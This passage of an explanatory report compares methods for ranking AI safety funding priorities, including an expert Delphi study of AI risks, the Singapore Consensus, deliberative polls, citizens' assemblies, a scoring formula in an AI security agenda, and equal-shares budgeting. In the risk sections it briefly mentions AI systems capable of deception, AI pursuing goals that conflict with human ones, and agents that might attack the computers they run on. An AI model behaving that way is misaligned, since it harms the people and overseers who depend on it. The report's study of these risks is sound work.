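| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

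| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

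"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks using AI. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own goals. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would fit both. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

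The average severity of these five risks differs by only 0.05 points, so their order means very little. Their chances of catastrophe differ more, but the intervals overlap.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, lists this as its first takeaway. The exact count could easily change, since the interval for false information extends below 10% and, according to the study, small changes to the scale could move individual risks across that threshold. The count also isn't a measure of the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could count under several risks.

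The percentages may also be too high. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The team found its results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a loose check, because a panel estimate of 20% would pass even if the true figure were 2%.

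### Why experts struggled with the severity scale

The experts' comments show problems with the scale that are not visible in the averages, including how to add up losses. Experts commenting on fraud and on cyberattacks spread the $100 billion threshold over five years and concluded that losses above $20 billion a year were catastrophic, and that AI-assisted crime had already passed that level. On this reading, a steady stream of scams belongs in the same category as an attack that kills over a million people. Another expert observed that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, this would count as a catastrophe on the scale even if society as a whole was flourishing.

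It was also unclear what experts should compare the harm with. One expert described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and die waiting. The scale could count all of those deaths, or only the deaths beyond those expected under the likely alternative, which might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get. Experts who choose different comparisons will give different ratings even if they agree on every fact about the formula.

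Combining ten kinds of harm in one scale causes other problems. The team concedes that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. This gap appeared when the team raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot with six experts, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The scale also has no column for harm to AI systems themselves, so the team left AI welfare out of its main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that experts thought it unimportant.

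Averaging the levels creates a further difficulty. Each step up the scale counts as one point, although it can represent a hundred times more harm. Here are two invented risks:

| | Risk X | Risk Y |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0% | 30% |
| Substantial | 40% | 20% |
| Severe | 60% | 30% |
| Catastrophic | 0% | 20% |
| Mean severity | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Expected financial loss | At most about $6 billion | At least $20 billion |

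X ranks higher on mean severity, but Y's expected loss is at least three times X's. A funder that wants to prevent the largest losses should look at the full spread of answers, which the Delphi study publishes.

Discussion can reveal confusion about a scale, but organisers can't easily fix the scale halfway through, because answers from different rounds would no longer be comparable. A funder could use an opening round only for definitions. Experts would try the scale on two or three examples and explain their answers. The organisers would settle how to add up losses and what to compare them with before anyone gave a rating that counted.

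### From severe risks to things worth funding

A funder can't turn this ranking directly into a list of grants, because the study didn't cover how tractable each risk was or which measures would work. The difference between the two scenarios looks like a substitute for a measure of tractability. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe was about 10 percentage points lower for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

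The study gives three possible reasons why the risks that started highest fell the most. Experts may have thought them easier to reduce, they may have had in mind mitigations that were already under way, or the higher numbers may simply have had more room to fall. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The team described the mitigations only briefly, so two experts may have imagined quite different policies. The scenario also covers efforts by governments and organisations in general without specifying their cost, and nobody estimated the effect of an additional $10 million.

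Research grants may do little to reduce some of the top-ranked risks. One expert called power centralisation stubborn because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. The study concludes that problems like this call for competition policy, protections for workers and other changes in governance, which safety teams inside AI companies can't provide. A foundation that funds technical work on AI models because power centralisation ranked high may have little effect on it, and might do better to fund policy research.

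A single project can also reduce several risks. Better protecting a model's weights could hinder both cyberattacks and weapons development. Suppose grant P cuts the chance of catastrophe from the top-ranked risk by 0.2 percentage points, and grant Q cuts it by 0.1 points for each of four lower-ranked risks. If the catastrophes are equally bad and don't overlap, Q does twice as much good, even though it doesn't reduce the top-ranked risk.

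The team suggests a follow-up Delphi study in which experts would rate mitigations on effectiveness and tractability. That would be much more useful to a funder, provided each mitigation had a stated budget and timeframe. The existing study is better suited to an earlier stage, when a funder decides which kinds of harm its list of options should cover.

### How far the experts persuaded one another

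The study's main text reports only final ratings, so it doesn't show how far the answers moved between rounds. A funder could calculate this from the individual ratings, which the team has published. The calculation should include only people who answered in both rounds being compared. Suppose the 58 people who didn't finish had put a risk at 10% and the other 214 had put it at 20%. The average would rise from about 18% to 20% when the 58 left, even though nobody had changed their mind.

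The published comments show that some experts revised their answers. One assigned more responsibility to governance bodies for AI that performs worse for some groups, reasoning that market incentives had failed to fix the problem. Another rescored competitive dynamics after reading the panel's comments and concluding that pressure to move quickly could be an underlying cause of many severe harms.

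Others kept their ratings and explained why they disagreed with the panel. One continued to call governance bodies "minimally responsible" for fraud, because judges aren't responsible for the crimes they try. The panel may not have disagreed with this expert about the facts at all. Some people took "responsible" to mean the one who should stop the harm, and others the one who should make somebody else stop it. (The team chose these comments partly for clarity and variety, so they can't show how common either reaction was.)

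Critics of the Delphi method worry that experts move towards the majority just because it is the majority. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, but everyone can still see where most of the panel stands. The best reply comes from studies in which researchers could check the answers. In a 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat the simple average of separate individuals in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. So revision seems to help on balance. But many of those experiments had students answer factual questions or make short-term forecasts, which is very different from judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030.

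How much agreement a panel reaches also depends partly on how organisers define it. The study counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% (50% in the supplement) were exactly on it. By this rule, experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The study takes this to mean that experts agree most at the extremes, which may be true, but the rule exaggerates the pattern. When the median is the top of the scale, at least half of the answers must be exactly on it, whereas a median in the middle can come from answers spread across the whole scale.

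Organisers can influence a Delphi panel through the feedback they choose to show. In this study, experts received an AI-generated summary of the comments on each risk, and one expert wrote a long objection to a view described in it. The team also showed the original comments, so experts could check the summary against them. This is a sensible safeguard, though busy people may read only the summary.

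The study had no control group of experts who answered again without seeing feedback, so it can't separate the effect of discussion from that of news. One expert, for instance, mentioned Sora 2, a video generator released during the study. A funder with 120 experts could randomly assign 40 to see comments and charts, 40 to see only comments, and 40 to see neither. If answers converged only in the group that saw charts, conformity would be the likely cause.

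### An expert conference: the Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 the Singapore government hosted a conference on AI safety research for more than 100 people, including academics and staff of AI companies from the United States and China. The conference led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out in May. It builds on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments.

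A conference of this kind usually begins with a draft by a small committee. Participants comment on it, meet to discuss it, and suggest changes. The committee then revises the text until most participants can accept it. They don't have to fill in a ballot, so there are no scores to combine.

The Singapore document divides technical safety research into three broad areas. Assessment covers measuring what AI systems can do and how much risk they pose. Development covers building systems that are trustworthy from the start. Control covers monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong. The document also identifies work that rival companies and countries have an interest in doing together, because an accident would harm them all.

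It doesn't rank the areas or say how much money any of them should get. This probably made agreement easier, because committee members lose nothing by accepting a topic another researcher wants to add, whereas if they had $100 million to divide, each added topic would leave less money for the others. "Priority" in the title therefore means that the research is worth doing, not that it should come before other research.

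An agenda like this is still useful to a funder. It provides shared terms and shows that competitors in different countries accept certain work as legitimate, which could matter to a government that wants to fund research jointly with another. It can also serve as a first list of options. The funder would then have to merge overlapping topics, attach a cost to each, and ask a separate panel to choose among them. It would also need to look for missing options, because the agenda covers technical research and omits most policy work.

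Conferences lack the protections of a Delphi study. People speak under their own names in front of colleagues, competitors and possible funders, and the first draft shapes the discussion. Publishing that draft next to the final version would let outsiders see what the participants changed. A final anonymous vote on each topic would show which topics had strong support and which only drew no objections.

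### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll measures what members of the public think after they have had a chance to learn about a subject. Participants take a survey, then read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups and question experts, and finally take the same survey again.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has run several forums on AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes one for Meta on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to Stanford FSI, 503 people in the United States and India took part in another forum in November 2025 about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf.

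In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation on AI regulation, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. It focused on proposals in a Colorado law about algorithms that help make decisions about people. Participants discussed consumer rights, the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems, and the use of AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing. The event didn't cover chatbots or other generative AI.

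The lab recruited 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. Members of a control group complete both surveys but don't take part in the event, as the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) explains in its account of a later forum on AI glasses and other wearables. A news story that changes people's opinions between the surveys should therefore affect both groups.

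Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 51% to 54% in the control group. Participants' support rose by 12 points, but 3 of those points would probably have been gained without the event, so its estimated effect is 9 points.

With groups the size of the national ones in October 2025, the margin of error on such a difference is around 9 points for a yes-or-no question, so a 9-point effect would be borderline. For the Colorado groups the margin is about 18 points, so the same effect could easily be chance. Both margins would be smaller if most people gave the same answer twice. Funders should therefore check the size of both groups in a deliberative poll before drawing conclusions from opinion shifts of a few points.

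### Do organisers and groups steer the result?

Whoever writes the briefing material can influence the result, much as a pollster can by putting a paragraph of background before a question. The effect could be stronger in a deliberative poll because participants spend hours with the material. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material for the wearables forum, and participants in Meta's chatbot forum questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Both safeguards should catch one-sided arguments, provided the committee and the panels include people who actually oppose each proposal.

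Neither safeguard helps with the choice of subject. A company can ask the public how its chatbots should behave without asking whether it should spend more on safety. The October deliberation started from an existing law, so participants considered its proposals instead of drawing up their own. A funder can reduce this problem by letting critics propose some of the options.

A control group can show that the event as a whole changed people's answers, but not whether the material, the experts or the conversation changed them, or whether the material was slanted. The organisers could send a third group the material without inviting them to the discussion. If this group's answers moved as far as the participants' did, reading was enough to explain the change. To test for slant, the organisers could ask two opposing organisations to write separate versions of the material. They would then give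 each participant one version at random. If the two versions led to very different results, the funder shouldn't rely on either result.

Members of the small groups may also conform, either because a confident speaker wins them over without a good argument or because they drift towards the majority view. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues tested for this in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), using 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or routine tendency for members to become more alike, move to extremes or adopt the views of the socially advantaged, though opinions within groups showed a faint tendency to converge.

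This is good evidence because it covers so many groups, but Fishkin, who invented the method, co-wrote the paper, so an independent replication would be welcome. The evidence also applies only to deliberative polls, where trained moderators try to get everyone to speak and participants fill in the final survey individually. Members of a group that has to agree on a joint text have more reason to go along with the majority.

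### Citizens' assemblies and the People's Panel on AI

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot and produce a joint text, usually a set of policy recommendations. The University of Edinburgh article *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* covers a report that calls for a permanent assembly on AI. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

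The People's Panel on AI was a small example. The British campaign group Connected by Data organised it in autumn 2023, during the week of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A specialist organisation selected eleven members of the public by lot. They attended talks at events held alongside the summit, questioned experts and wrote recommendations together. They wanted an international body to govern AI, a central role for citizens in British decisions about it, more public education, and help for workers whose jobs would change.

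With eleven people, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 30 percentage points even for a random sample. The reasons they gave may be more informative than their agreement, and a funder could use them to write better questions for a larger survey.

Deliberation usually involves few people because it is expensive. Organisers of an in-person event pay for recruitment, travel, hotels, moderators and the participants' time. Moving it online removes some of these costs. Stanford used an AI-assisted platform for its forum on AI agents. The four-country forum had 1,545 participants, an average of nearly 390 per country, which is enough to detect moderate changes of opinion. However, people may build less trust on a video call than over a weekend together.

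*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) went further in replacing face-to-face discussion. Many people take part in online dialogues, and a ranking method is used to find statements that appeal to groups that usually disagree. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, turns the points of agreement into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public help refine the draft before a final vote.

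This could involve far more people than a citizens' assembly, but the language model could also skew the result, since a small change of wording can alter what a clause requires. Participants should at least see which statements each clause came from. Searching for common ground is also a poor way to divide a fixed sum. Most people might agree that AI should be safe and still disagree about whether the next $10 million should go to biosecurity or to protecting jobs, and a method that selects for agreement would tend to leave that dispute out.

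### Asking a deliberating public to divide a budget

The public deliberations described here dealt with rules, company policies or general recommendations. None of them divided an AI safety budget, and there seems to be no public record of one that did. The Singapore conference and the Delphi study didn't allocate money either.

A funder could run a trial with 200 members of the public and a control group of the same size, asking both to divide $20 million among five kinds of harm before and after the first group deliberates. Specialists would estimate what the money could achieve against each harm, and participants would discuss how much each harm matters compared with the others. The final ballot should be private and individual, to limit conformity.

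The result would be in dollars. If participants raised the average amount for biosecurity from $4 million to $6 million, and the control group went from $4 million to $4.5 million, the event would have added about $1.5 million. The organisers should also ask participants why they moved the money. If many say they had not known that other funders already pay for most work on job losses, the control group could learn this from one more line in the questionnaire, and the next survey might not need a deliberation.

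## Turning answers into a ranking or a budget

If 20 people each rate 30 options, the funder has 600 numbers and still doesn't know what to fund. An aggregation rule usually gets from one to the other in two stages. It first gives each option a single score, then uses the scores and the costs to decide which options get money. (Pairwise choices have scoring methods of their own.)

### Mean or median

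The mean depends on every answer, while the median (the middle answer) stays the same however extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Five specialists' estimates of how much $10 million would solve ranged from 0.1% to 2%, with a mean of 0.56% and a median of 0.2%.

If the specialist who said 2% misread the question, the median is the better summary. But if each of the five is equally likely to be right, the funder should expect the money to solve 0.56% on average, and the median leaves out the 2% possibility, which matters most. So the mean suits amounts such as deaths, dollars and percentages, provided someone has asked the outliers to explain their answers. If nobody can check for mistakes, the median is safer.

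Ratings are harder to average because they aren't amounts. "Strongly agree" is a 5 only because someone numbered the answers that way, and *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that any such numbering is one of infinitely many. Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether to treat ordered answers as numbers. According to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), many defend the practice for scales that combine several questions, but most agree that it is wrong for a single question. Surveys of funding priorities nearly always ask people to rate each option with single questions.

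The median avoids this problem. Renumbering the answers doesn't change which option has the higher median, as long as the answers stay in the same order. But many options will tie, because a five-point scale has few possible medians.

Plain averages of ratings seem acceptable for ranking options but poor for measuring how much better one option is than another. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tested how people use rating scales and found that most treat the steps as equal or nearly equal. They then recalculated over 40,000 published estimates from more than 80 papers with different numbers assigned to the steps. Most results kept their direction under any plausible numbering, although about a quarter of the results on wellbeing could be reversed. The relative sizes of effects changed much more easily. The studies covered subjects such as life satisfaction and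 trust, so they are only indirect evidence about funding priorities.

### What multiplying ratings assumes

A funder who has ratings of importance and tractability will want to combine them. IAPS multiplied the two averages to get its "promise" score. Multiplication makes sense for amounts, such as units of harm and the percentage of them a grant would avert. Multiplying ratings requires two further assumptions.

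One is that the scale starts from a true zero. An area that a grant could not advance at all should score zero, however important it is, but on a scale from 1 to 5 its tractability is 1, so its score equals its importance rating. Numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 fixes this and can change the order. In the IAPS survey, controlling access to model weights (4.75 for importance, 2.75 for tractability) scored 13.1, just above training stronger systems with the help of weaker ones (4.00 and 3.22), which scored 12.9. On a scale from 0 to 4, the scores would have been 6.6 and 6.7, reversing the order.

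The other assumption is that each step on the scale adds the same amount. If each step instead means ten times as much, which could be reasonable for harms that range from hundreds of deaths to millions, the ratings should be added, not multiplied. An area rated 5 and 1 then totals 6, and one rated 2 and 3 totals 5, so the first is ten times as valuable. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the first area and 6 for the second, which ranks the less valuable area higher.

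Dividing importance by effort has the same weakness. Suppose project J is rated 20 for importance and 4 for effort, and project K is rated 8 for importance and 1 for effort. If a 4 means four times the work of a 1, K ranks higher, by 8 to 5. If a 4 means only twice the work, J ranks higher, by 10 to 8. Asking for effort in staff-years or dollars, even as a rough range, is safer because people can divide by those without guessing what a 4 meant.

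### How the 2026 AI security agenda scored its projects

The agenda in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually well-documented example. Most of its authors work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, or at the research organisation RAND. The agenda covers protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, using AI for cyber defence, and containing AI agents that might attack the computers they run on.

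The team collected judgments in three rounds:

- It invited 30 senior specialists to scoping interviews, and five took part. Their ideas led to a first list of 60 projects.
- Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates, which left 68. The participants rated each project's importance individually from 1 to 5 before discussing their reasons in small groups. They could skip projects.
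- Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, rated how much effort each project would take. Effort included coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money.

Two researchers also searched for existing efforts on each project over roughly the past five years. They left out student projects, hackathon demonstrations and anything else too small to make substantial progress. The team then combined the three measures:

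cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+1" stands for the new project. If three efforts already exist, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit, because the formula divides the value equally among all of them. This is a crude allowance for neglectedness. A large government programme and a small nonprofit count the same once both pass the test of scale, and secret work inside companies or governments doesn't count. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and say the count had the least influence of the three factors.

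### Turning a 5 into 100

Before averaging the importance ratings, the team converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. It based these values on the wording of the scoring guide that the participants had used. The conversion can reverse a ranking, as in this invented case with ten experts:

| | Answers | Plain mean | Median | Mean after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project G | Ten 4s | 4.0 | 4 | 10.0 |
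| Project H | Nine 3s and one 5 | 3.2 | 3 | 10.9 |

H wins because one person gave it a 5, although the other nine rated it below G. This may be the right result. If a 5 means a hundred times as valuable as a 3, and each expert is equally likely to be right, H has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 100, which is worth as much as a certain 10. But the result then depends entirely on one expert, who may have rated H too generously.

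The conversion had a similar effect on the real ranking. For each of the ten projects with the highest importance scores, only one distribution of answers fits the average and standard deviation that Gekker and colleagues published, so the plain averages can be worked out:

| Project | Importance after conversion | Share of raters who answered 5 | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 44% | 4.00 |
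| Government intelligence on threats for AI labs | 46.75 | 42% | 4.33 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 42% | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing (protecting data and weights while in use) | 42.73 | 36% | 4.36 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 36% | 4.09 |
| Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | 33% | 4.17 |
| Organisations for sharing information on incidents | 37.89 | 33% | 4.00 |
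| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 33% | 3.83 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | 31% | 4.00 |
| Provable prevention of dangerous actions | 35.20 | 30% | 4.10 |

The ranking follows the share of 5s, and the other answers only break ties. Everyone who rated confidential computing gave it a 4 or a 5, but it ranks below the deterrence strategy, which got a 3 or less from a third of its raters. If the ranking used the mean, confidential computing would come first of the ten and the deterrence strategy would tie for seventh. If it used the median, all ten would tie at 4.

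The right order depends on whether participants reserved a 5 for projects ten times as valuable as those rated 4. Kaiser and Lepinteur's index measures how unequal the steps of a scale are, from 0 (all equal) to 1 (a single step covers the whole range). The conversion scores 0.76 because the step from 4 to 5 covers 82% of the range. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider 0.5 a substantial departure from equal steps and found that extreme cases are rare. But most people in their experiments had no scoring guide like this one, so the workshop participants may well have used the scale as the guide described. The organisers could have checked by asking each participant how many projects rated 4 they would give up for one rated 5.

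### Importance against cost-effectiveness

The team published two lists of priorities, one by importance and one by cost-effectiveness. The project ranked most important is the national deterrence strategy, in which the US government would commit in advance to responses such as sanctions if another country stole a model's weights. The project ranked most cost-effective is a resource hub, a free online collection of security guidance and training material.

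| | Resource hub | National deterrence strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 8.75 | 46.89 |
| Effort × (existing efforts + 1), worked out from the other two rows | About 3.8 | About 260 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 2.29 | 0.18 |

The strategy is more than five times as important, but the formula's divisor is nearly 70 times as large. The score tables don't list effort and existing efforts separately, so a reader can't tell whether the strategy scored low because it is difficult or because others are already working on it, and a funder would respond differently in each case.

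Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* explains the contrast by saying that the cost-effective priorities are basic shared tools the field still lacks, while the most important ones mostly need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. That seems right for most of the projects, but the hub's first place depends on one person's answer. Only one set of answers fits its published figures: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The single 5 supplies 100 of the 105 points. If that person had answered 4, the hub's importance would have dropped to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.33, putting it outside the top ten.

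Even a reliable cost-effectiveness score would only help decide what to fund first, because once the hub exists, a second one adds little. A government could build the hub and still have the capacity for a deterrence strategy, which no foundation could adopt alone.

Anyone using the agenda should work from the full table of scores. The summary's list of the ten most cost-effective priorities omits the auditing protocols, which came second with 1.74. The text also says that two projects made the top ten on both measures, but in the table only the auditing protocols did. The other project, a risk management framework for AI agents, came 11th on importance.

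### Commercial interests in the agenda

Some of the authors could profit if funders follow their advice. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded and partly own Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI companies and governments. The disclosure statement lists four kinds of recommendation that could expand Irregular's market: red-teaming specifications (standards for simulated attacks), auditing protocols, public-private partnerships and security standards. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the chapter on governing agents favours such tools. He did his part of the work while at RAND.

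RAND had independent reviewers check the paper. They had no financial interest in organisations the recommendations could affect, and they read the full disclosure before starting. RAND asked them whether the interviews, the workshop or the scoring could favour the authors with a stake, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

This is a serious safeguard, and few similar exercises report anything like it. But Irregular's researchers had helped design the interviews and the workshop, and reviewers brought in at the end can't rerun either. The paper also lists the workshop participants' sectors but not their employers, so outsiders can't tell how many of the raters had a stake of their own.

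With plain means, the auditing protocols would have dropped out of the top ten on importance. Their plain mean is the lowest of the ten projects in the table above, and lower than the 4.00 for the risk management framework for agents, which is not in the table. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the conversion for this reason, and the scoring guide gives an innocent explanation. Still, a team with money at stake would do well to publish its formula and conversion before it collects any ratings, and the anonymous ratings afterwards, so that readers can try other rules.

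### From a ranking to a budget

The simplest way to turn scores into a budget is to fund the options from highest score to lowest, skipping any that cost more than the money left. *Participatory Budgeting* (2023) reports that the vast majority of cities that let residents vote on spending use this method, with vote counts as the scores.

Suppose a funder has $6 million to divide among six projects that cost $2 million each. Of 100 voters, 60 support the three projects on biosecurity and the other 40 support the three on job losses. The biosecurity projects get 60 votes each and win all $6 million. The job-loss projects get nothing, and would get nothing even if 49 of the 100 voters supported them.

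The method of equal shares is meant to prevent this. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* describes these steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters on paper. Here each voter gets $60,000.
2. Set aside any project whose supporters can't cover its cost together.
3. Count the votes for the remaining projects. A supporter who can afford only half of what the others would pay counts as half a vote, and one with no money left doesn't count.
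4. Fund the project with the most votes and charge its supporters as equally as possible.
5. Repeat until the supporters of the remaining projects can't afford any of them.

The 60 biosecurity voters start with $3.6 million between them. Each voter puts $33,333 toward one project, which leaves the group with $1.6 million, not enough for another. The 40 others start with $2.4 million, put $50,000 each toward one project and have $400,000 left. The funder has now paid for one project from each set and has $2 million left.

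Partial votes matter when groups of supporters overlap. Suppose ten of the biosecurity voters also support one of the job-loss projects. After paying for biosecurity, they have only $26,667 each left, so they put in all of it. The other 40 supporters pay $43,333 each. Each of the ten counts as about 0.6 of a vote, which gives the project 46 votes instead of 50.

### Spending what is left over

The method of equal shares often leaves money unspent in real elections. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) found that equal shares on its own spent 45% of the budget on average. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* found that it spent 60–70% in simulations with votes from Warsaw. The main cause is people who vote for only one or two projects, because their shares go unused if those projects lose. When the simulations counted only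 voters who had chosen at least eight projects, the method spent more than 90%.

Organisers therefore need a completion rule for the leftover money. The standard one raises every voter's share slightly on paper and reruns the selection, repeating this until the next increase would select projects that exceed the budget or until no other project fits. In the example, when the share reaches $66,667, the biosecurity voters can afford a second project. This funds two biosecurity projects and one on job losses, close to the 60–40 split. Organisers can instead give the leftover money to the project with the most votes or save it for the next round. Giving it to the project with the most votes has the same result here but is generally less fair to minorities.

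Wieliczka in Poland was the first city to use equal shares, in 2023. Its 6,586 voters had one million złoty to spend on environmental projects, and 30 of the 64 projects on the ballot won. According to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), 18% of voters got none of the projects they had chosen; it would have been 28% if the city had funded projects in order of votes. The method's two inventors, Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron, worked on this analysis, but anyone can check the result from the ballots. About half the voters had chosen only one project, so the completion rule had to raise each share from about 151 złoty to 313. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* calls a large increase a bad sign because it gives some voters far more influence than others. Aarau in Switzerland avoided part of this problem by having people spread ten points over at least three projects.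 *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that 17 of the 33 projects there won.

### When equal shares goes wrong

Equal shares can reject an expensive project that nearly all voters support, a result few people would defend. In 2020, residents of Helenka, a district of the Polish city of Zabrze, had two projects to choose from. An upgrade of sports facilities, which would have taken the whole budget, had 403 supporters. A plant sculpture, which cost 2% of the budget, had 11. Equal shares would have given those 11 voters 2.7% of the budget, so they could have bought the sculpture, and the remaining money would not have covered the sports facilities. As Papasotiropoulos and colleagues point out, over 97% of the voters would have got nothing.

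A security programme that needs most of a funder's budget could lose to a small grant in the same way. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues saw no case like Helenka's in elections where every project cost less than 30% of the budget, so a cap on project size would help, although it could exclude good projects. The organisers could also compare the chosen projects with those a simple vote count would select, and fund whichever set more voters prefer. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues propose a new version of the method that lets supporters overspend their shares by a limited amount.

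Another risk is that, when ballots use scores instead of ticks, equal shares can choose an option that nearly all voters score far below the alternative. Suppose 99 voters give option A 100 points and option B 2, one voter gives A 1 point and B 2, and the budget covers only one option. Equal shares picks B because it ranks each option by the supporter who gets the fewest points for her money, and under A that one voter would pay a full share for a single point. This can't happen with approval ballots. Voters can also game the method by leaving a popular project off their ballots, so that others pay for it and they keep their shares for something else.

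There is a strong case for using equal shares with a public panel, because people disagree about which harms matter most and a 40% minority has a reasonable claim to some of the money, particularly if it comes from taxes. Specialists who disagree about which method will work have no such claim, since one side is probably wrong and the funder wants to back the side that is right. But a funder that can't tell which side is right may still want to fund both, and equal shares gives it a way to divide the money that doesn't depend on the programme officer's preferences.

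### Public weights and expert estimates

Most of the rules so far mix judgments of value with judgments of fact. A funder can separate the two by asking the public how much each harm matters and asking specialists how much each project would reduce it. To score a project, the funder multiplies the public's weight for each harm by the specialists' estimate for that harm, then adds up the results.

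Suppose two projects cost the same:

| | Reduction in harm 1 | Reduction in harm 2 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Project Y | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Y scores higher if the public cares equally about the two harms, and X scores higher if the public puts 80% of the weight on harm 1. The two projects tie at 60%, where both score 2.2. This break-even point is often more useful than the scores, because a funder who is confident that the public's weight on harm 1 is well above 60% can choose X without knowing the exact weight. It also shows how much the specialists' estimates matter, since it would rise to 75% if X reduced harm 1 by 2 units instead of 3.

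The weights have to refer to the same units as the estimates. If specialists measure harm 1 in thousands of lost jobs and harm 2 in deaths, the public has to say how it would trade a thousand jobs against a death. Asking "Which is more important, jobs or safety?" won't produce that weight, because one person may be thinking of ten thousand jobs and another of ten million. It would be better to ask, "Would you rather prevent 5,000 people from losing their jobs for a year, or prevent one death?" Varying the number of jobs would show roughly where people switch from one choice to the other.

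Adding up the scores also assumes that the harms don't overlap. The Delphi study's categories do overlap, so a project that prevents an AI-designed bioweapon would get credit twice. The researchers advise against combining their figures into a single total, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A funder who wants to add up harms should count outcomes, such as deaths or lost income, rather than the ways they happen.

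The last choice is whether to average people's weights or take a vote. If 55% of the public gives harm 1 a weight of 0.5 and the other 45% gives it 0.8, the average is 0.635 and X wins, even though 55% of the public would prefer Y. Averaging takes into account how strongly people lean towards X or Y, which a vote ignores. Neither method is clearly right, so the funder should decide in advance which one to use and publish both results.

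### Reporting disagreement

A single score doesn't show whether people agreed. The usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the answers from their mean. For the AI security agenda, converting the answers to a scale from −10 to 100 made this measure nearly useless. Gekker and colleagues give the example of seven experts answering 4 and three answering 5. The standard deviation is only 0.48 on the original scale but 43.5 after the conversion, which is larger than the mean of 37. They therefore calculated disagreement on the original scale and showed it as a colour next to each project, from white for full agreement to red for a panel split between 1 and 5.

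This is a good solution for a reader who only wants to know which scores to distrust. It can't show what kind of disagreement there was, because very different answers can have the same standard deviation:

| Number of experts answering | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
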